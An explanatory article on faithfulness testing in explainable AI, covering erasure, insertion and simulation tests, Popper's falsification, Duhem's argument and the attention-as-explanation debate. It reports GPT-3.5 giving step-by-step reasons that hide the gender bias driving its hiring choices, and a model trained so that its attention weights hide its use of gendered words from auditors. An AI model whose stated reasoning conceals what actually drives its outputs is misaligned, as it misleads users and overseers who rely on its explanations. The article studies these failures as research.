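# Why faithfulness tests can refute an explanation method but not certify it

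## What is a faithfulness test, and why is the correct answer unknown?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output, such as a medical diagnosis or a hiring recommendation. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare the explanation with, so researchers rely on faithfulness tests, which are experiments that check some condition a faithful explanation should meet.

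Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, ran a small experiment of this kind. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, which of two applicants was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. They told the model to think step by step, so every answer came with written reasons. Across 100 trials, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time. It cited the candidates' traits or skills in its reasons in 85% of cases and their age in 62%, but never cited gender.

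Matton and colleagues then swapped the two genders and left the rest of the question unchanged. If age, traits and skills had determined the choice, Candidate B should have kept winning. Instead, B's share of the trials fell from 74% to 30%, and Candidate A, now a 54-year-old woman, won 70%. The written reasons still did not mention gender. One reply from before the swap cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, while one from after it cited the older candidate's age and life experience.

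The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 can give reasons that omit a bias, but its percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Matton and colleagues wrote the questions to elicit unfaithful answers, pairing a gender stereotype with weak evidence for each candidate, which the model could use as a pretext. They discarded replies in which the model refused to choose. A second model, GPT-4o, decided which factors each reply cited. The researchers checked only 20 of those decisions by hand and found no mistakes. Still, only gender changed between the two questions, so it affected the choices, and the written reasons didn't mention it.

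### Explanations, faithfulness and plausibility

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as "the information provided from the model to the user". This deliberately broad definition covers saliency maps, free-text justifications and chains of thought. A saliency map scores each part of the input, such as each word of a review or each pixel of a photograph, by its importance to the output. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer.

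An explanation method is a procedure that produces explanations. In the nursing experiment, the method was to prompt GPT-3.5 for step-by-step reasoning, and the explanations were the 200 texts it produced. A method can produce a good explanation for one input and a bad one for the next, so judging an explanation and judging the method require separate evidence.

The position paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. GPT-3.5's reasons for its nursing choices were plausible, because a hiring manager could read any one of them and find nothing odd.

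*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, gives two extreme examples of how much an explanation's faithfulness can differ from how convincing it is. The first is a copy of all the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. This would be perfectly faithful, but it would convince nobody because nobody could read it. The second is produced by asking the audience which features they would use to make the decision, then presenting their answer as an explanation of the model. The audience would find it entirely convincing, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

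An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can do more damage than an obviously poor one, because people have less reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

### Why there is no ground truth

Most evaluations in machine learning compare a model's outputs with known correct answers. To score a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, for example, a researcher checks its outputs against labels that people have already assigned. Scoring explanations in the same way would require an independent record of how the model arrived at each output.

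Models do not come with such a record. Someone with full access to a model can save every number it computes while producing an answer, but those numbers, like a copy of the weights, are complete and unreadable. Turning them into a statement like "the candidate's gender tipped the decision" is what the explanation was supposed to do. Outsiders often lack even the numbers, because many language models offer the public only an interface for sending and receiving text, as Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*

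Even a complete log of a model's computation would leave room for dispute about what a correct explanation of it should contain. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare one such process with another. They add that researchers do not know which models or decisions can be mapped to human-readable concepts. The field also has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues found that researchers tend to define it case by case, through whichever measurement they use.

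Image explanations have the same problem. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) concedes that the "correct" saliency maps are generally unknown. The position has not changed much with newer models. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reviews the current tests and still describes them as proxies, because a model's reasoning has no observable ground truth. The main exceptions are artificial tasks and simple models, where researchers know in advance which features matter.

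Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Someone who rates an explanation without understanding the model can only report whether it seems sensible, which measures plausibility. For the same reason, researchers cannot hire annotators to write the correct explanations for use as an answer key.

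Their rule extends to human-provided labels. Annotators asked to mark the important words in the review "This movie is great. I love it." would choose "great" and "love". Suppose a badly trained classifier relied on the word "this" instead. A saliency map that highlighted "this" would accurately describe the classifier but score badly against the annotators' labels. Labels record what people think the model should do, but an explanation method also has to work when the model makes a mistake and does something else. In the nursing case, raters would probably have preferred "she has more life experience" to "she is a woman", even though gender was the factor that changed the answers.

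Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of judging faithfulness by whether explanations help people work better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the output when content words are highlighted, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight is a false claim about what the model relied on.

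The rule still allows for human judgment. Matton and colleagues, for example, chose which feature to swap and decided what the result would mean. But the rule excludes treating a reader's impression of an explanation as evidence about the model. The ERASER benchmark, a widely used collection of language tasks that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, takes a similar approach. According to *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), it measures faithfulness automatically, by re-running the model on altered input, and uses human ratings only for plausibility.

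### Four kinds of test

Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they test for consequences that should follow if an explanation is faithful. These consequences concern what happens when someone changes the input, changes the model, or uses the explanation to predict the model's behavior. Much of the literature uses one of four versions of this approach.

Erasure tests suit saliency maps. The researcher deletes the words that the map ranks as most important and runs the model again; a large drop in the model's confidence in its original answer is a pass, and little or no drop is a fail. ERASER turns this into two scores:

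- Comprehensiveness is the probability of the original answer on the full input, minus its probability once the important words are gone. A high score is good. If the film-review classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full text and 0.40 without "great" and "love", the score would be 0.55.
- Sufficiency is the probability on the full input, minus the probability when the model sees only the important words. Here a low score is good, because it means those words were enough to carry the prediction.

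Neither score comes with a natural cut-off, so in practice a pass often means doing better than some rival method.

Weight randomisation changes the model and keeps the input fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares the map that a method produces for a trained network with the map it produces after the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. The method passes if the two maps differ substantially. It fails if they stay similar, because a map that stays similar without the learned weights cannot be describing what the model learned.

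Input editing suits explanations in ordinary language, which have no scores to rank and often contain words that the input does not. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a word or short phrase that changes the model's prediction, then look for it in the new explanation. The explanation passes if it contains at least one inserted word and fails otherwise. In one example, the model had to decide whether a description of a man in a black suit supports, contradicts or is neutral toward the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Changing "a suit" to "a blue suit" moved the model's answer from neutral to contradiction, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which fails the test because it omits "blue". The nursing swap is a similar test that changes a whole concept instead of a single word.

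Simulation tests measure whether an explanation helps an observer, who may be a person or another program, predict what the model will do on new inputs. The explanation passes if the observer's predictions are clearly more accurate with it than without it, and fails if they are no more accurate. The measure is called simulatability. An observer who believed GPT-3.5's nursing rationales would have wrongly expected Candidate B to keep winning after the swap.

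Relying on a human observer reintroduces some of the problems that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to avoid. As Lyu and colleagues note, when a person guesses wrongly, the explanation may have been unfaithful, or it may have been faithful but the person could not follow it. If the explanation is a set of executable rules, the researcher can avoid this problem by running the rules and counting how often their output matches the model's.

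All four procedures examine the model's reasoning only indirectly. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, call their tests self-consistency checks because these compare some of a model's outputs with others. Linking each test's result to faithfulness therefore requires a further assumption, such as that deleting a word does nothing except remove it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"This explanation is faithful" and "this method is faithful" can sound interchangeable, and the second of them is itself ambiguous. Applied to the nursing experiment, there are three different things someone might be asserting:

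- This explanation is faithful. The reply that credited Candidate B's problem-solving skills accurately describes how GPT-3.5 reached that particular answer.
- This method is usually faithful. Step-by-step prompting yields accurate explanations of GPT-3.5's answers to most questions of some stated kind.
- This method is always faithful. It yields an accurate explanation for every input and, on the most ambitious reading, for every model.

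These methods do not all test the same claim. Atanasova and colleagues' edit can show that a single explanation is unfaithful, and counting such failures over a dataset gives a failure rate on that test. Weight randomisation checks whether a method's output generally depends on the model, not whether a particular map is right.

Matton and colleagues measure faithfulness for both single questions and whole datasets. For each question, they estimate how much each concept in it changes the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite that concept as an influence. The question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so 1 is a perfect match and a negative score means that the explanations tend to cite the wrong concepts. A dataset's score is the average over its questions. GPT-4o scored 0.56 on a dataset of 30 questions about social stereotypes, but that average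 didn't reveal its estimated score of −0.34 on one question, about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. Estimates for single questions are rough, and the 90% interval for this one runs from −0.92 to 0.28.

Much of the early research was about whether a method is always faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model's process and loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They therefore expected every method to fail such a strict standard. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs. Calling a method "usually faithful" then requires two numbers, one for how often its explanations are acceptable and one for how close an acceptable explanation must be to the model's reasoning.

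The nursing result is evidence against the claim that GPT-3.5's step-by-step reasons always include whatever influenced its choice. It can't be used to estimate how often they do, because Matton and colleagues picked a question that was likely to go wrong. The result is also less decisive about individual replies than it first appears. GPT-3.5 chose the man in 26 of the 100 original trials. Whether its rationale for that choice should have mentioned a factor that pushed against it depends on how much an explanation must include to count as faithful.

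## Why can a test refute but not certify?

All four kinds of test share a logical form. Call the condition that a test checks C. In the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, C is that the explanation contains at least one of the inserted words that changed the model's answer. The argument from the result to a verdict has three steps:

1. If an explanation is faithful, C holds.
2. If C fails, the explanation is therefore unfaithful. This inference is valid, and logicians call it *modus tollens*.
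3. If C holds, nothing follows about whether the explanation is faithful. Concluding that it is would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because unfaithful explanations may meet C too.

In the example of the man in the black suit, the explanation failed because it left out "blue". The explanation "A blue suit is not a black suit" would have passed, and it gives a sensible reason. But it would have passed even if the model had changed its answer for a different reason, for instance because sentences with a colour word were usually contradictions in its training data.

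Atanasova and colleagues define two tests that can label an explanation "unfaithful" but give no label to one that passes. The second test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and runs the model on it. In one case, the model answered "neutral" and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this into a new pair of sentences, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and the model now answered that the first implies the second. Because the stated reasons led to a different answer, the test labeled the explanation unfaithful.

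Lyu and colleagues state that tests of necessary conditions can only disprove faithfulness, by finding counterexamples, and that an explanation that passes all of them may still be unfaithful. They wrote this about tests they call axiomatic, which include weight randomisation, but the logic applies to any test whose condition is necessary but not sufficient. They add that passing more tests gives more confidence in practice, though this falls short of certification.

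Refutation has its own requirements. Step 2 relies on step 1, which usually needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the inserted word itself changed the answer. C also has to be something an explanation could fail, because almost anything could count in favour of an explanation if nothing could count against it. "The explanation is written in English" is therefore a useless C. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about describing a model's internal states in words, makes the possibility of failure a condition of any worthwhile check.

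### Popper's asymmetry

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on a similar imbalance. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argues that experience can falsify a scientific theory but never verify it. He traces this to the form of universal statements, which "are never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". A singular statement reports a particular observation. We cannot deduce that all swans are white from any number of sightings of white swans, but one black swan shows that the claim is false.

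"This method is always faithful" is a universal statement in Popper's sense, so one unfaithful explanation can refute it, but a thousand passed tests would not prove it. The claim that a method is usually faithful is probabilistic. Buchholz and Raidl (2022) point out in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* that probabilistic hypotheses are not universal statements, so Popper's idea doesn't directly extend to them. One unfaithful explanation is compatible with a method that is faithful 95% of the time, so refuting the 95% figure would require estimating how often the method fails.

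According to Popper, a positive result can support a theory only temporarily, because later negative results may overthrow it. He calls a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", but denies that passing makes it true, or even probable. The argument about faithfulness tests doesn't require a claim this strong. Someone can accept that a pass certifies nothing and still believe, as Lyu and colleagues do, that it should raise confidence.

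He also concedes that a determined defender can always evade a refutation, for example by adding an auxiliary hypothesis after the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* separates the simple logic of falsification from its practice, where an apparent counterexample may be a measurement error and scientists often keep theories that conflict with some of the evidence.

Faithfulness is harder to verify than the colour of swans because it can't be seen. A zookeeper can verify that all the swans in one zoo are white by looking at each one, but someone who examined every explanation a method produced could establish only that C held each time. Popper's asymmetry is therefore only part of the problem, and a pass falls short of proof for three separate reasons.

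### Unfaithful explanations can meet the condition too

An explanation may have to do very little to pass the insertion test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses this test to compare ways of improving a model's explanations. The added word is a random adjective or adverb, and a program searches each new explanation for it. The unfaithfulness rate is the number of explanations without the word divided by the number of changed predictions, and a lower rate counts as better.

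An explanation method could fill in the template "The first sentence is X, the second sentence is Y, and so the answer is Z." Because it copies the whole input, the added word would always appear in the explanation. The method's unfaithfulness rate would be 0%, the best possible score, although the template contains no information about how the model chose Z. Nobody has proposed such a method, and a low score for a serious method may well reflect something better than copying, but we can't tell from the score alone.

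A wrong explanation can also pass the weight randomisation test. Suppose a saliency map correctly ranks the pixels of a photograph by their importance to a model, and passes because the ranking changes enough when the model's weights are randomised. Reversing the ranking would make it as wrong as possible, with the most important pixel last. The reversed map would still pass, because reversing the rankings from both before and after randomisation leaves the difference between them the same.

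An erasure test would probably catch the reversed map, since deleting its top-ranked pixels should barely affect the model. This is a good reason to run more than one kind of test. Atanasova and colleagues got quite different results when they ran two tests on the same systems. For one system on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like the one about the suit, the insertion test found a failure for 35.63% of all inputs and the reconstruction test for 9.7%, though the researchers could reconstruct only about 40% of the inputs. But even passing ten tests wouldn't certify an explanation as faithful, because every faithful explanation should pass them all, but some unfaithful ones might too.

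### Nobody can try every input

Even if C guaranteed faithfulness whenever it held on every input, a researcher would still have to show that it did. In an erasure test on a 20-word review, each word can stay or go, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to choose which words to delete, counting the choice to delete none. Trying 1,000 of them, which is a lot for one explanation, covers about 0.1%. Each additional word doubles the total, which reaches about 1.1 trillion for a 40-word review. Replacing words adds still more inputs. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 words, replacing just one word of the 20-word review gives another 999,980 versions.

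A random sample of deletions can still show roughly how common failures are, but it cannot rule out failures among the untested deletions, which may include the case that matters.

Jacovi and Goldberg make this point about an assumption behind many tests, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It implies that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. They call the assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a disproof needs only suitable counterexamples, whereas a proof would require checking a very large number of examples, "or even the entire input space". Their objection is about the size of the search, while Lyu and colleagues object that the conditions are only necessary, so meeting them on every input would still not prove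 faithfulness.

The experiments of Atanasova and colleagues show how much a result can depend on the search. They chose the words to insert in two ways. One used random adjectives and adverbs from WordNet, a large database of English words. The other used a second neural network, trained to propose insertions. Both searches tried four random positions in each input and four candidate insertions at each position. On CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense, one system gave these results:

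| Search | Inputs with an unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|
| Random words | 41.60% |
| Trained network | 46.38% |
| Both searches combined | 59.04% |

The system was the same in every row. For more than 12% of the inputs, the random words exposed a failure that the trained network missed. Someone who had used only the network would have counted those inputs as passes. The researchers acknowledge that trying more positions and candidates could expose more unfaithful explanations, though it would take more computation. They warn against reading their figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

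### Different processes can give identical outputs

A complete search would still leave the last problem, which an example with only four possible inputs makes clear. Exclusive or, usually written XOR, takes two bits, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose two models compute it by different routes:

- Model 1 computes (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*). It checks that at least one bit is 1 and rules out the case where both are.
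- Model 2 computes (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*). It checks for each of the two winning combinations separately.

| *a* | *b* | Model 1: *a* or *b* | Model 1: not (*a* and *b*) | Model 1 output | Model 2: *a* and not *b* | Model 2: *b* and not *a* | Model 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
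| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate columns differ, but the output columns are the same. Consider the explanation "The model checks that at least one bit is 1, then rules out the case where both are." It describes Model 1 faithfully but not Model 2, yet it correctly predicts Model 2's outputs on all four possible inputs. Editing the input doesn't reveal the mismatch, because changing a bit only produces another row of the table. Erasure doesn't reveal it either if deleting a bit means setting it to 0.

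There are many more ways to compute XOR than these two. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts 56 distinct formulas that compute it using only "and", "or" and "not", with at most three levels of nesting. Behavioural evidence cannot distinguish between them. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, and Méloux and colleagues compare it to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same experimental predictions.

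*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026), a recent preprint, states the point as a theorem about chains of thought. It considers detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning is faithful from how the model responds to interventions, such as edits to the prompt or the reasoning. If one model's written reasoning produces its answer and another's is only a by-product, but both models respond identically to every intervention, no such detector can tell them apart. It would receive the same data from both models and return the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of them.

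This theorem is conditional, and it leaves open how often real models with faithful and unfaithful reasoning respond identically. A detector could use a difference in their responses to even one intervention. The XOR models are an extreme case because they have only four inputs on which to differ. Two large language models that reason differently will probably disagree on some input. But a tester can't use a pass to rule out any of the rival processes without knowing where they disagree.

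### What if only the outputs matter?

The XOR argument assumes that faithfulness concerns the route a model takes. Some researchers think an explanation should ignore the route. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if they work differently inside. An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its share of the credit for the output. Their principle of implementation invariance requires these scores to be identical for functionally equivalent networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states this more formally, requiring the scores to depend solely on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs.

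Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons for the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. First, attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, and that definition doesn't refer to how the network is built. Second, networks tend to have more weights than they need, so training can produce different sets of weights that compute the same function, perhaps because of different random starting values. It would be odd for the explanation to depend on which set it produced. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends the principle in similar terms and criticises a method that inspects a network's first layer, because two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

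The principle rules out two popular methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation. Sundararajan and colleagues show that both can give different scores for equivalent networks. Gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an input feature changes, depend only on the function. The chain rule of calculus guarantees that working backwards through the layers gives the same gradient as measuring it directly. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation replace gradients with differences over larger steps, and the chain rule doesn't generally hold for those.

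Their own method, integrated gradients, obeys the principle. It starts from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. A feature's score is the distance it moved multiplied by the average gradient along the way, and the scores add up to the total change in the output. For a network that computes XOR, take both bits at 0 as the baseline and *a* = 1, *b* = 0 as the input. Bit *b* didn't move, so its score is 0, and bit *a* gets a score of 1 because the output rises from 0 to 1. The scores are the same whether the network takes Model 1's route or Model 2's, and in both cases they correctly identify which bit made the difference.

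If faithfulness meant only this kind of agreement with a model's behaviour, exhaustive testing could certify an explanation. Matching the model on every input would be sufficient as well as necessary, and it would not matter that different computations can produce the same outputs. Checking four inputs would certify the XOR explanation "The output is 1 exactly when the bits differ". But a model with a 50,000-word vocabulary has roughly 10^94 possible inputs of exactly 20 words, which is far too many to test.

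Jacovi and Goldberg found the same idea underlying many faithfulness tests. They call it the model assumption, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They too note that it would allow a proof in theory, because explanations could count as faithful if every model that perfectly mimicked the original received the same ones. However, they were describing what researchers assume, and they left whether the assumption is true for later work.

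Lyu and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation method need not satisfy implementation invariance, which requires the same explanation for any two models that give the same output for every input. Their counterexample is sorting algorithms. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both return the same sorted list for any list of numbers, but an explanation that described splitting and merging would be accurate for merge sort and wrong for insertion sort. Lyu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that every sorting algorithm should have the same explanation.

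The choice of definition affects failures as well as passes. Suppose a method correctly describes the different routes that Model 1 and Model 2 take to their decisions. The method is unfaithful under the model assumption, because it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions, but it is fully faithful if faithfulness concerns the reasoning process.

The sorting example is persuasive about explanations that describe steps, as a chain of thought purports to do. It has less force against Sundararajan and colleagues' narrower aim of measuring how much each input feature contributed to an output, because a list of scores for two bits does not describe which logical operation came first. Those scores may be enough for someone who only needs to predict a model's outputs, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge a pragmatic position that accepts several incompatible explanations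 as long as each is useful.

But how a model computes its output matters in practice once someone modifies the model. If someone removes the part of Model 1 that rules out two 1s, Model 1 will output 1 when both bits are 1. Model 2 has no such part, so an engineer who relied on the Model 1 explanation would not find it there, even though the explanation had predicted all of Model 2's outputs correctly.

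## When does a failed test not refute?

A failed test refutes an explanation only if a faithful explanation really would have met condition C. That usually depends on an auxiliary assumption, which we can call A. With A written in, the argument becomes:

1. If an explanation is faithful and A is true, C holds.
2. C fails.
3. Therefore the explanation is unfaithful, or A is false, or both.

One example of A is the assumption that similar inputs and outputs mean similar reasoning. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. The model labels both "cat" with similar confidence, but it might rely on body shape in one and ear shape in the other. A faithful method would report this difference and so fail a test that relies on the assumption.

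### Duhem's argument

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains his argument that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups. A hypothesis predicts nothing observable unless combined with other beliefs, such as beliefs about how the measuring instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one belief in the group is wrong, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed".

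Duhem's example was an experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the reverse. The physicist Foucault found that light travels faster in air, which seemed to refute the particle theory. Duhem argued that the failed prediction also relied on assumptions about how water affects the particles. He thought physicists could have changed those assumptions and built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result.

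The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge. If we look for the brick houses on Elm Street and don't see any, we can conclude that there are none, or that we are on the wrong street. Quine thought some ways of revising our beliefs were more sensible than others, but that the observation alone doesn't force us to choose a particular one.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption can be good science. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the anomaly.

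In both cases, astronomers could look for the proposed planet. Someone who blames an auxiliary assumption for a failed faithfulness test should likewise find a way to check that assumption separately.

### Different attention, same prediction

Researchers have argued since 2019 about a failed test of attention, a component of many language models. Attention gives each word in the input a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The model uses these weights to average its internal representations of the words. The weights look like a saliency map when they are shown as colours over the text, and many papers presented them as an explanation of the model's output.

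Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights are faithful explanations, mainly on BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They expected faithful weights to agree with other measures of each word's importance, and they expected very different weights to produce a different prediction.

The attention weights often failed the first condition. On IMDb, a set of film reviews, their average rank correlation with gradients was 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging.

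To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights and left the rest of the model fixed. They shuffled each input's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the output by more than a small amount (0.01 for text classification).

One negative review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The original weights highlighted "waste", but the search found weights that highlighted "was" instead. With either set, the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

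The model's output depends on a weighted average of scores, one for each word position. If the positions of "waste" and "was" both have a score of −4.6, moving all the weight from one to the other leaves the average at −4.6 and the output probability at 1/(1 + e^4.6), or about 0.01. The position of "was" can have such a negative score because the network processes the surrounding words before computing it. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing of information caused the problem.

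"Attention is not Explanation" concluded that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations, and advised against using attention weights to identify the words responsible for an output. It found an exception in hospital records that the model classified as diabetic. Changing the weights for these records changed the prediction substantially, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

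### Which assumption was wrong?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, rejected the assumption that attention weights can be detached from the model that computes them. Training adjusts the attention component together with the rest of the network, so overwriting the attention weights removes the link to that network that made them a candidate explanation. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each input, so they hadn't shown that any single trained model would produce them all.

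Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the assumption that a prediction has only one correct explanation. They regard attention as providing one possible explanation. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, or word-like units, which the model combines into a single number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same number.

They then checked how much depended on the first assumption by training an adversary, a new network that imitates the original's predictions but uses different attention weights. For each input, the training minimised this quantity:

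TVD(*ŷ*ₐ, *ŷ*_b) − *λ* KL(*α*ₐ ‖ *α*_b)

TVD measures how far the adversary's prediction *ŷ*ₐ is from the original's prediction *ŷ*_b. KL measures how far its attention weights *α*ₐ are from the original weights *α*_b, and *λ* sets how strongly training rewards that difference. The adversary computed its attention weights for all inputs from one set of learned parameters, so training couldn't fit them to each input separately.

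Such adversaries exist. On IMDb, one matched the original model's accuracy, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014, but its weights diverged by an average of 0.405 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter still thought the input-by-input search had greatly exaggerated how easy the weights were to manipulate. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while a trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1.

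Their own figures still support Jain and Wallace's case fairly strongly. With a larger *λ*, the IMDb adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.022. On SST, a set of single sentences labelled by sentiment, the weights could change almost freely with little effect on the predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next asked whether the adversaries' weights were as useful as the originals. They gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes every word without seeing its neighbours. The table shows that network's F1 scores. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The Diabetes and Anemia datasets contain hospital records.

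| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary's weights were much worse than the original model's on every dataset except Anemia. On SST and IMDb, they were even worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that attention weights from ordinary training carry meaningful information about which words matter. But the result doesn't establish faithfulness, because weights can pick out words that help a second network without showing how the first network used them.

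They also found that some of the original datasets were poorly suited to testing attention as an explanation. On AG News, a news dataset, forcing the original type of model to weight every word equally lowered its F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model barely needs attention for a task, changing the attention weights will have little effect, and that result is weak evidence about tasks where attention matters.

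### What survived on each side

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing. They also accepted that a model could make the same predictions with very different attention weights, and said this should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce their substitute weights, and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations.

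Faithfulness tests refuted the claim that attention weights identify the one set of words responsible for a prediction, but they did not establish the broader claim that attention explains nothing. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's work, cautions against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourages researchers to test each task separately.

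Part of the disagreement was about what a faithful explanation must do, which more experiments could not have settled. Equally good alternatives count against an explanation if it must identify the only set of words responsible, but not if it may give one sufficient reason among several. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight ways of measuring faithfulness and argues that the concept leaves such choices open.

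Wiegreffe and Pinter's test also relied on assumptions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that if nobody knows which explanations are plausible for a dataset, a large divergence could mean that the adversary found either a misleading explanation or another good one. It also argues that making the adversary copy the original model's mistakes pushes it to learn similar patterns in the data, and therefore similar attention. The test may not suit every task, since *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get it to produce different weights on question answering or inference tasks.

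*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) avoids the complaint about detached weights by changing attention through training, so the misleading weights are the ones the model uses. In one case described by Lyu and colleagues, a model that predicted people's occupations learned to pay almost no attention to words like "he" and "she" while still using them to predict. An auditor who looked at the weights would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored gender. This is strong evidence that low attention doesn't guarantee low influence, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model.

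*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which covers newer models, still describes the status of attention weights as contested and notes that the original studies mostly examined classifiers, not models that generate text.

### Deleting words can create strange inputs

Erasure tests have a similar problem with their auxiliary assumption that deleting a word only removes it. Deleting "great" and "love" from "This movie is great. I love it." leaves "This movie is. I it." The classifier probably saw nothing like this in training. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that if the classifier's confidence falls, the reason may be the unusual input and not the loss of important information.

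This could give an unfaithful saliency map an undeserved pass on comprehensiveness, or make a faithful one fail on sufficiency. Suppose the classifier relied on "great" and "love" in the full review, but its confidence drops when the input is only those two words because its training data had no reviews that short. A map highlighting those words would get a bad sufficiency score even though it was right about the full review.

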